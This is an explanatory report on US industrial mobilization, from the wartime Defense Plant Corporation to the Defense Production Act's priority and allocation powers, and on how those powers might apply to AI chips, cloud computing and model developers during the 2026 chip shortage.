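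### Why the government became a landlord

Few officials had intended this. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender founded in the Depression, was the obvious source of money for new factories. Its head, Jesse Jones, predicted in 1940 that private investors would pay for most of the permanent expansion. Manufacturers were less keen to invest, because the Army had abruptly cancelled its contracts after the First World War.

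In June 1940 Knudsen asked the RFC to finance an aircraft engine plant near Cincinnati for Curtiss-Wright. The RFC would lend the whole cost at 3 percent, and the company would repay $800 for each engine out of the price the Army and Navy paid. Clifford Durr, an RFC lawyer, objected that the company would end up owning a factory that taxpayers had bought. Jones approved the loan anyway, but Curtiss-Wright turned it down. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, the company feared that orders would stop before it had paid for the plant. The repayments would also have inflated its apparent profits, which the law capped at 8 percent of the contract price.

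Durr proposed that the government own such plants and lease them to manufacturers. Congress passed the necessary law that month, and in August the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), to build them. The Army, the Navy or the WPB chose the projects, and the DPC's small staff often approved them within a day. Curtiss-Wright's engine subsidiary leased its plant for a dollar a year, and the government would be left with the empty factory if the war ended early.

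Firms had other options. Under an Emergency Plant Facilities contract, a company borrowed from a bank to build a plant and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly instalments. But the instalments started only when the plant was finished, so banks still saw a risk, and most firms came to prefer a DPC lease. A company that built with its own money could deduct the cost from its taxable income at 20 percent a year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. Companies used this concession on $6.5 billion of plant. Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, think the concession mostly rewarded safe investments that firms would probably have made anyway.

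### How much the government paid for

The DPC financed about 2,300 projects. Bossie and Mason put its spending at $7.8 billion, out of $9.7 billion authorized, while American Affairs gives $9.2 billion. Their estimates of its share of the country's new plant also differ, with Bossie and Mason putting it at one-third and American Affairs at roughly two-thirds.

The lower share is probably right for the DPC, and the higher one fits the federal government as a whole. The War Production Board reported that federal agencies financed about two-thirds of the expansion of facilities in 1942 and 1943, and a little over one-third in 1944. Ownership at the end of the war also supports this reading. The DPC owned between 10 and 12 percent of industrial capacity, about half of the government's total, and the armed services and other agencies owned much of the other half.

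The government's share varied widely between industries. In the table, the spending figures come from Bossie and Mason, and the production shares come from American Affairs.

| Industry | DPC spending | Share of US production from DPC investments |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and aircraft engines | Just over $3 billion | 71% |
| Synthetic rubber | Just under $0.8 billion | 96% |
| Magnesium | Part of $2.2 billion for all metals | 90% |
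| Aluminum | Part of the same $2.2 billion | 58% (smelting and refining) |
| Steel | Part of the same $2.2 billion | Private firms made most of the investment |

Bossie and Mason attribute the pattern to risk. Steelmakers already had mills, customers and a familiar technology, but nobody knew what a magnesium or synthetic rubber plant would be worth in peacetime. Even so, some steel companies refused to expand at their own expense. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, said he was not justified in spending his stockholders' money on plants with no commercial value. The DPC financed mills for several steel companies, and the government built a $200 million steel plant in Utah, its most expensive industrial plant outside the atomic programme.

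### Alcoa as tenant

In the aluminum industry, a private company could run a plant for the government and profit from it without owning it. Alcoa had made all the country's raw aluminum since 1888, and its managers assured officials that it had enough capacity for the defence programme. But in 1941 the Office of Production Management calculated that the aircraft programme would leave the country at least 600 million pounds short of aluminum.

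The Office wanted half of the new capacity to go to other producers. DPC staff had a contract with Reynolds Metals ready to sign when Jones took over the negotiations and spent a week in private talks with Alcoa's chairman, Arthur Davis. American Affairs lists the terms that he brought back:

- Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of new capacity with DPC money, and Reynolds would run 100 million pounds of it.
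- Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the net profit from the DPC plants it ran and pay the rest as rent. The DPC would cover any loss.
- If demand fell below 75 percent of Alcoa's capacity, the DPC's plants would have to cut production by twice as much as Alcoa's own.
- Alcoa would set the price of the bauxite ore that it sold to the government's plants.
- The DPC would pay for a plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, to make alumina, the refined ore that smelters use, and Alcoa would run it.

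Under these terms, if a plant made $2 million in a year, Alcoa would keep $300,000 and pay $1.7 million in rent. If it lost $2 million, the DPC would make up the loss. In a slump, a 10 percent cut at Alcoa's smelters would mean a 20 percent cut at the government's. Alcoa risked very little as a tenant, and the terms protected its own smelters from competition with the government plants it ran.

Durr warned that the contract probably broke antitrust law, and a Senate report called it far too favourable to Alcoa. American Affairs blames Jones's bargaining for the fact that less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Officials who defended working with Alcoa also had a reasonable argument, since no other company had made aluminium on a large scale.

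Aluminum did come into surplus, and in 1944 the WPB shut about half of the country's ingot capacity, keeping most of the closed capacity on standby. Its policy was to make the cuts at government-owned plants until private plants could return to civilian work.

### Reynolds as competitor

Reynolds, which made foil and other aluminum products, imported about half of its raw aluminum from France until the war stopped the shipments and it had to buy from Alcoa. Time's *ALUMINUM* reported in 1940 that the RFC had approved a $15.8 million loan for Reynolds to build its own smelters. The RFC later lent another $4.2 million towards a plant that would use power from the Bonneville Dam, according to Time. Reynolds owned these smelters and owed the money, unlike a firm that leased its plant from the DPC.

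The Justice Department had been suing Alcoa as a monopoly since 1937, and a decision was still years away. The RFC's loans made Reynolds a competitor much sooner, although Reynolds got only a small part of the capacity that Jones allocated in 1941.

### Prices, profits and mines

Allotments depended on the supply of metal, and raising the price of all copper to get a little more of it would have been expensive. To increase the supply, another RFC subsidiary, the Metals Reserve Company, spent about $2.75 billion on metals and minerals from 51 countries. From 1942 it also paid premiums to copper, lead and zinc mines. Each mine sold its quota at the ceiling price, and the company paid more for anything above the quota.

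For example, suppose the ceiling price for copper is 12 cents a pound and the premium is 5 cents. A mine has some poor ore from which copper costs 15 cents a pound to produce. At the ceiling price it would leave that ore in the ground, but with the premium it earns 2 cents on each pound. The rest of the copper still sells for 12 cents. By the end of 1944, 3,412 mines had quotas. The government paid nearly $82 million in premiums that year, up from $64 million in 1943, and got the extra metal without owning the mines.

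Price ceilings covered most other goods as well. In October 1944 the price administrator, Chester Bowles, told his advisory committees that industrial prices had risen by less than 3 percent since the spring of 1942, and the cost of living by about 9 percent (Bowles (1944), in *Our Pricing Objectives in the Reconversion Period*). The ceilings supported the allotments because allotments often exceeded the supply, and with free prices a mill could have served the highest bidder first.

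Cost-plus contracts protected many firms from losses, and Congress used an excess profits tax to take back part of what firms earned above a normal return. In 1942 it set the rate at 90 percent. The high rate also made the fast write-off for new plants more valuable, so companies gained more by building plants of their own. On a $1 million building, a firm could deduct $200,000 a year instead of the usual $50,000. At a 90 percent rate, the extra $150,000 cut that year's tax by up to $135,000.

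### When the government seized a plant

The government also took control of private firms by force, mostly because of labour disputes. In June 1941 Roosevelt sent soldiers to take over North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped production. He seized the coal mines during a strike in May 1943. The War Labor Disputes Act, which Congress passed over his veto that June, gave him explicit power to take over plants where a dispute threatened war production. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after the company defied an order from the War Labor Board.

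These seizures gave the government possession of a business, but the owners kept the title and usually got the business back after the dispute. A history of American cases from the Democracy Collaborative, whose author is sympathetic to public ownership, defines nationalization as bringing privately controlled assets under "public authority", which would include a seizure. If nationalization requires a change of ownership, however, Roosevelt did not nationalize the mines.

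Officials could not have settled these disputes by rationing metal. A steel allotment was no use to a factory whose workers had walked out, and withholding steel from an aircraft company would have hurt the Army as well as the company.

### Selling the factories

Some officials wanted the government to keep its factories after the war. Durr hoped to keep a few as a check on private contractors' prices. Ickes suggested putting the plants into public holding companies and giving the shares to returning servicemen. Business leaders fought these ideas, and Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, warned against a permanent "socialization of enterprise". They had allies inside the DPC, where senior officials had written purchase options into the leases.

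The Surplus Property Act of 1944 set several aims for the sales, including a fair price, less monopoly, and help for small businesses and veterans. These aims often conflicted, and few buyers wanted a bomber factory after the war. In May 1946, U.S. Steel bought the Utah plant, which it had run for no fee, for less than a quarter of what it had cost to build. Dodge and Sitaraman report that the government recovered only 35 percent of the cost of the DPC's facilities. The rubber plants were an exception. The government kept them until the mid-1950s, by which time synthetic rubber could compete with natural rubber, and sold them for slightly more than they had cost, according to Bossie and Mason.

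The government gave up some income in aluminum to create competitors for Alcoa. Attorney General Tom Clark told Congress that the DPC's $670 million of aluminum plants could not compete in private hands unless Alcoa was broken up (Time). W. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of surplus property, suggested leases under which the operator would keep 15 percent of the profits and the RFC would bear most of the losses, much as in Alcoa's wartime contract (Time).

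Reynolds got a five-year lease without a subsidy, but the rent was low. It paid between $535,000 and $1.07 million a year for a smelter at Jones Mill, Arkansas, or about 2 to 4 percent of the $29 million the smelter had cost. The lease also included Hurricane Creek, the alumina plant that the DPC had paid for under Alcoa's 1941 contract. That plant raised Reynolds's alumina capacity to 1,755 million pounds, against 2,100 million for Alcoa, Time reported. Kaiser also leased plants, and the two newcomers each eventually held about a quarter of the American market, so Clark had been too pessimistic.

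The government kept some of its war plants. The Air Force still owns one in Fort Worth, Texas, and a private contractor still runs it. Lockheed Martin now builds F-35 fighters there.

### What allotments could do without new plants

The WPB left iron castings for engines and trucks out of the Controlled Materials Plan, and in 1944 unfilled orders for them piled up as they had for rolled steel before the plan began. The WPB thought this showed what allotments could do, but foundries were also short of workers, so allotments might not have cleared the backlog. The plan treated private and government-owned mills alike.

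For steel, allocation probably mattered more than public investment. Steel production in 1944 was about a third higher than in 1940, so the Requirements Committee was mostly dividing the output of mills that had existed before the war. For aluminum, new capacity mattered far more. By the end of 1943 the country was making about six times as much as in 1939, and production peaked that year at 1.84 billion pounds. If DPC plants made 58 percent of it, other plants made only about 770 million pounds. Alcoa might have expanded further without government plants, but in 1940 its managers saw no need to. The country could not have built the same air force with less than half the aluminum, however carefully the committee divided it.

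These plants also had to be built first, and some took as much as two years to finish. Spending on new facilities peaked at $21.8 billion in 1942, before the plan took effect. By the time officials were allotting aluminum, the government had paid for much of the capacity.

The state did not need to own the plants for this, since it could have paid for them and let the companies keep them. The Curtiss-Wright offer would have done that, but it still left the company exposed if orders stopped. Manufacturers wanted somebody else to bear the risk. Durr insisted on public title mainly because he thought the government should own what it paid for, and because owning the plants would limit war profits.

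Legal ownership also gave the government less control than it might seem. Postwar auditors found that the DPC had received no current reports on what its plants were producing and selling. Its records were so poor that it could not be sure it had got back every plant it had paid for. Contracts, schedules and allotments determined what a DPC factory made, as they did in a factory owned by its operator.

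## Which of these powers does American law still give the president?

American law still lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business and divide up scarce supplies, as the War Production Board did. Both powers come from Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, and as of early December 2026 they were due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed them. The president's power to seize a factory is much narrower than Roosevelt's was, and he cannot control prices without a new vote of Congress.

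### A war law that Congress keeps renewing

Most of the wartime economic powers lapsed after 1945. When the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman asked Congress for new ones, and it passed the Defense Production Act that September. Congress modeled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). The Act originally had seven titles, and Congress let four of them lapse in 1953.

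| Title | Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Putting defence orders first; allocating supplies | In force until 11 December |
| II | Requisitioning property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and equipment to expand production | In force until 11 December |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settling labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and property credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
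| VII | Definitions, voluntary agreements, review of foreign takeovers | Mostly temporary, with a few permanent provisions |

Title III serves some of the same purposes as the wartime Defense Plant Corporation. The government can lend to manufacturers, promise to buy their output, and install its own equipment in their factories. Recent presidents have used it heavily. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million under Title III for oil refineries, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in the 2027 budget. Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the Act has become a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. Title III can add capacity, but only Title I lets the president decide who gets existing output.

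### The second Controlled Materials Plan

The Korean War mobilization repeated much of the Second World War mobilization, with some of the same people. Truman put Charles Wilson, who had won the struggle with Eberstadt at the WPB, in charge of a new Office of Defense Mobilization. The National Production Authority, in the Commerce Department, began in October 1950 with a single priority grade, DO. That avoided the long series of grades that had failed in 1942, though officials later added a higher grade, DX.

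In July 1951 the government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminum, with claimant agencies and Class A and Class B products. Defence spending strained the economy less this time, peaking at about a seventh of national output, against roughly two-fifths in the Second World War. The plan ended in June 1953, but a reduced version, the Defense Materials System, set aside metal for military and atomic programmes until 1984, when the Commerce Department merged it into the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. That system's rules, in 15 CFR part 700, still govern industrial orders under Title I.

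### The steel seizure of 1952

The Korean War also produced the leading case on what a president may do without a statute. The steelworkers' union and the mills could not agree on a contract. A government board recommended a wage increase, and the companies refused to pay it unless the price controllers let them charge more for steel. Wilson resigned over the dispute in March 1952. On 8 April, hours before a strike was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf.

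The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Two statutes did allow seizures, one of them Title II of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts have followed more closely, said that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority and weakest when he acts against its will.

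The union struck for 53 days, and the companies got their price increase in the settlement. Congress let Title II lapse the following year, so a president could not use it today to take over an AI company's data centres.

The other statute that Black mentioned is still law. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces need and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. The section was written for factories, and a data centre probably would not count as a plant that manufactures "articles or materials". The government would owe the owner fair compensation.

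### How a rated order works

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act contains two separate powers. The first lets the president require that contracts he considers necessary for national defence take priority over all others, and require any firm he finds capable of the work to accept them. In practice officials use it through rated orders. A rated order must carry four things:

- a rating, such as DO-A1, in which A1 identifies military aircraft
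- a specific delivery date, since "as soon as possible" does not count
- the signature of someone authorized to place the order
- a statement that the order is for national defence and that the supplier must follow the regulation

DO orders come before unrated ones, and DX orders come before both. The Pentagon's top officials reserve DX for a few programmes. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. In 1942, mills went by the date of the order instead.

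Suppose a company makes 1,000 servers a month and has sold its output for the next six months. The Pentagon places a DO order for 100 servers, for delivery in March. The company must accept it, and commercial customers wait for those 100 servers. Then a DX order arrives for 950 servers in the same month. The company must fill the DX order first, which leaves 50 servers for the DO order and none that month for commercial customers.

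A supplier must reject a delivery date that he cannot meet, but he has to offer the earliest date that he can. The fact that he has promised the goods to an unrated customer is no excuse. He may also refuse the order altogether in certain cases:

- The buyer will not meet his regular terms of sale or payment.
- He does not supply the item or perform the service.
- He makes the item only for his own use and has sold none in the past two years.
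- The buyer, if it is not the government itself, makes the same item.

A supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO-rated order and 10 to answer a DX-rated order, with much shorter limits in some emergencies. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one.

The rating then passes down the supply chain, as it did in the war, because a contractor with a rated order must use the same rating to buy the parts he needs for it. To prevent the padding of 1942, the regulation forbids anyone to use a rating to get more than he needs, or sooner than he needs it.

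The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the Defense Department used this power to place about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most contractors treat them as routine paperwork, and few commercial customers notice them.

### Who pays when an order jumps the queue

Section 707 of the Act protects a firm from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress gave wartime suppliers nearly the same protection in 1942. A federal appeals court applied Section 707 broadly in 1976, when Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late airliners. McDonnell Douglas had put military work first during the Vietnam War, often after informal requests from officials rather than formal ratings, and the court held that informal requests could also excuse the delay.

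The protection is only a defence. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the section does not oblige the government to repay a supplier for what it spends on lawsuits. Hercules had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory contracts and wanted the government to cover its share of a settlement with veterans.

Customers who lose their place in the queue probably get no compensation. In 1918 the government took a steel company's whole output, including plate that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy cheaply. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government owed Omnia no compensation because it had made the contract impossible to perform but had not taken it. An AI start-up whose cloud provider gave its chips to a rated customer would face the same precedent.

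The penalty for wilful disobedience is still a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, as in 1942. The fine was worth roughly $200,000 in today's money when Congress first set it, but it would hardly deter a large technology company now. The threat of prison might deter the company's executives, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

### The allocation power

The second power in section 101(a) lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary for national defence. Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the Second War Powers Act. The Commerce Department's regulation provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a firm to do something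 or to stop doing it. An allotment limits how much of a material, service or facility anyone may use for a particular purpose.

The regulation also places limits on officials that the wartime rules did not. They may allocate only when priority ratings cannot meet defence needs, or when relying on ratings would severely disrupt the ordinary economy for a long time. They may not ration at the retail level, and they must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The department set these limits itself, however, and could change them by issuing a new rule.

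Congress set another limit in section 101(b). Before a president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the section's wording ties them to control of the civilian market. That narrower reading fits practice better, since nobody makes a scarcity finding for each of the Pentagon's 300,000 orders.

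Officials have rarely used this Title I power since the Cold War, and no president has used it to divide a whole industry's output since the Korean War. The government allocated the country's oil in the 1970s, but under a separate law, the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1973. The closest recent use of the Title I power came during the pandemic.

### What happened in the COVID-19 emergency

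On 18 March 2020 President Trump issued an order finding that protective equipment and ventilators met the conditions of section 101(b), which gave his officials both Title I powers over them. Nine days later he told the Secretary of Health to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. In April it signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. The episode is weak evidence that the government can force a company to make a new product, because General Motors was willing and the dispute was mostly about price and speed.

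The allocation power went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Under a rule it issued in April 2020, customs officers held exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while the agency decided whether to keep them in the country. This was much less control than the wartime plan involved, because the agency did not tell each hospital how many masks it could have.

The government also put ratings on vaccine contracts, and these displaced other medicines. Horizon Therapeutics warned in December 2020 that patients would face a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because the factory that filled its vials had to make room for vaccines. The shortage followed from the ratings, as the resort owner's missing generator had in 1942, without anyone in the government deciding that these patients should wait.

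### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but it depends on renewal by Congress, which has sometimes let it lapse. Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023, often for short periods. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

The Act lapsed a second time when a six-year renewal ran out. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the defence law of December 2025 moved the date to 30 September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported that a stopgap funding law Trump signed early in September 2026 extended the government's defence production authorities again. The Senate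 Appropriations Committee's text for that law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December.

Government funding was due to run out on the same day. The White House suggested another stopgap bill to fund the government until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a package that would combine funding with the annual defence bill, though its contents were still under negotiation (Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Either bill would need a clause extending the Act to keep it from lapsing.

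The Act's protection from lawsuits and its ban on price and wage controls without a joint resolution of Congress are permanent, so they would survive a lapse. During the lapse of 1990 and 1991, President George H. W. Bush kept military priorities going for the Gulf War under the Selective Service Act and another old statute. Those laws cover orders for the armed forces, so they would be a poor basis for allocating chips among civilian users. Congress also made its 1991 renewal retroactive to the day the Act had expired.

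Some in Congress want to renew Title I but narrow it. A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to September 2031. It would let a president use the priority power only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it looks because presidents declare national emergencies easily, but it would make the president say publicly what the emergency was. The House Rules Committee (2026) also posted an amendment to the defence bill in June that would limit some uses of the power in the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

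### Does it cover cloud computing and AI models?

Title I plainly covers AI chips. The Act defines "materials" to include components and products, and a 2012 executive order puts the Commerce Department in charge of everything outside food, energy, health, transport and water.

Cloud computing is a slightly harder case because a customer who rents cluster time receives no goods, so the government would have to call it a service or a facility. The Act defines services to include any effort needed for the development, production or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology, and also for "other national defense programs and activities". Facilities include buildings and services relating to their use. Rented computing seems to fit these definitions comfortably. The government may even have more freedom than it would with chips, because the findings required by section 101(b) apply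 only to a "material". Read literally, the Act would let a president allocate cluster time among civilian customers without finding that it was scarce. A court might reject that reading, since Congress can hardly have meant to protect buyers of copper but not buyers of services. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also asked for clear wording from Congress before it accepts that a statute gives the executive a new power of great economic importance.

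Ratings would apply to only some of the chips. Google, Meta and others use many of their own chips for their own work, and a firm may refuse a rated order for something it has not sold in two years. If it has sold some, the regulation requires it to supply only as much as it used to sell. That exception would not apply to an allocation order.

Whether the president can compel access to an AI model is an even harder question. If a developer already sells access, the government can probably demand to be served before other customers. But if the government asked for an unreleased model, or for one without its usual restrictions, the developer could answer that it does not supply such a product or that the restrictions are part of its regular terms of sale. The government could reply that the Act itself lets it compel any firm "capable" of the work, and that the grounds for refusal exist only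 in a regulation. No court has settled the question.

Before 2026 the government had used the Act on AI developers only to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act's power to investigate industry to order companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and on very large clusters. The order resembled the WPB's demand for bills of materials, except that no allocation followed. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

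### The threat against Anthropic

The question of access to a model arose in February 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to the Associated Press and Axios, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon might cancel the contract, declare the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

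Amodei refused publicly two days later. He called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth did not invoke the Act, so its reach stayed untested.

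The Pentagon already had Claude and was not waiting behind other customers. It objected to the conditions of use, which a priority order does not change. To change them, it would have had to argue that Title I lets the government set a contract's terms as well as its priority. The word "conditions" in the allocation power gives that argument some support, but the regulation lets a supplier insist on its regular terms. Forcing the company to train a different version of Claude would have been much harder to justify.

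### The reported plan for Nvidia

In the other episode, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd, according to the Berliner Zeitung (2026). The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the Act to press the board to bring him back. One person told the Post that officials could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would have disrupted its plans and cut its profits.

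A Pentagon official said that the conversations described by three unnamed people "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior colleagues had made such a proposal (Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*). It is unclear whether anyone raised the idea with Nvidia or the president.

The Act gives a president no power to choose a company's chief executive, and the reported plan would have worked only as a threat. It would probably also have been unlawful. The regulation bars officials from using a rating to order more than they need. Bill Greenwalt, a specialist on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts for this purpose, according to The Daily Beast (2026). He thought the government would have had more leverage by restricting the company's exports,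 which it does under other laws. Even if the orders were unlawful, Nvidia would have had to fill them while it fought them in court, and its commercial customers would have had to wait.

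## Are AI chips scarce and controllable in the way that steel was?

A government order could make Nvidia's commercial customers wait because Nvidia has no chips to spare. For most of 2026 buyers have wanted more AI chips than the factories could make. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls on chip exports to China, concludes in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) that chip manufacturing has replaced electric power as the tightest limit on new AI computing. The steel shortage of 1942 was similar, but the steel mills were in the United States, whereas most of the factories that make AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea.

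### The shortage in 2026

An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, which manufacturers cut from a silicon disc called a wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and feed it data. Logic dies and HBM were both in short supply in 2026.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, which other companies design. It makes the newest Nvidia and Google processors on its 3-nanometre lines. CNAS reports that these lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent from late that year, sometimes higher because TSMC was postponing maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and had booked all the output of a planned Arizona factory before construction began.

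HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so a manufacturer that switches to HBM makes much less ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026.

Suppliers now expect the shortage to last longer than they did in the spring. In April TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that supply would catch up with demand in 2027. In June he called the year's growth "insane", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. By October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), a Korean report of its investor call titled *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The Korean memory maker SK hynix (2026) forecast that month that demand would exceed supply through 2030.

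These companies gain when customers believe that chips will stay scarce, because worried customers sign longer contracts. Orders also tend to overstate needs, as the wartime agencies' claims did. SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). During an earlier chip shortage, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described allegations that some buyers were ordering two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the rest (Leonard (2021), in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*).

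Rental prices are better evidence, because customers have to pay them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the older H100. Even the A100, which came out in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although chips usually lose value as better ones appear. The figures come from a data firm by way of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital company that invests in AI.

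The level of rents is harder to establish. In mid-October, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That gap is nearly as large as the H100's reported 35 percent rise for the whole year, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The H200's rise is too large to be explained by such a gap.

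The government held down the price of metal during the war. Nobody does this for AI chips, but customers are waiting for them too. TSMC and the memory makers sell much of their output under long-term contracts, and CNAS notes that other buyers cannot get that capacity at any price.

The shortage could also end suddenly. Investors have begun to doubt that spending on data centres will pay off, and some AI companies have called for slower development. An analyst told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers cut back (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

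### Why supply responds slowly

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, partly because chipmaking needs rooms cleaner than an operating theatre. Supply in 2026 therefore depended on what companies invested several years earlier. According to CNAS, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The memory makers were losing money at the time.

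Chipmakers had reason to be careful about expanding. When a shortage raises memory prices, every producer builds factories, which open after demand has fallen. These cycles have reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

TSMC has nearly 20 factory projects under way, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives the timetable for several of them. A 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start mass production in the first half of 2027, a second factory in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nanometres and is also converting some of its 5-nanometre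 equipment, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call, *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

SK hynix is more cautious. It will build the shells of new factories early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

During the war the Defense Plant Corporation took over much of the risk of building factories. Today chip customers carry some of that risk by paying deposits on long contracts. Because factories take so long to build, a government that began rationing chips in 2027 would mostly be dividing the output of factories that companies had already built or started, and could do little to increase that output in the short run.

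### From the designer to the developer

An Nvidia AI chip passes through companies in several countries. Nvidia designs it in California and orders the logic dies from TSMC. SK hynix, Samsung or the American company Micron supplies the memory. TSMC usually packages the dies and memory together, using a method called CoWoS that nearly every major AI chip needs. Other manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, and a cloud company installs the servers in a data centre and rents computing time on them to an AI developer.

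| Step | Main companies | Where the work is | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google; Huawei and others in China | Mostly the United States | United States; China for its own designers |
| Logic dies | TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Taiwan; the United States for Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea | South Korea; the United States for Micron |
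| Packaging | TSMC, plus some contract packagers | Mostly Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Servers | A dozen or so, including Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro | Several countries | The country of each plant |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and dozens of smaller firms | Mostly the United States, but spread worldwide | The country of the data centre, and the owner's home country |
| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI; Moonshot, Alibaba and others in China | Mostly the United States and China | The developer's home country |

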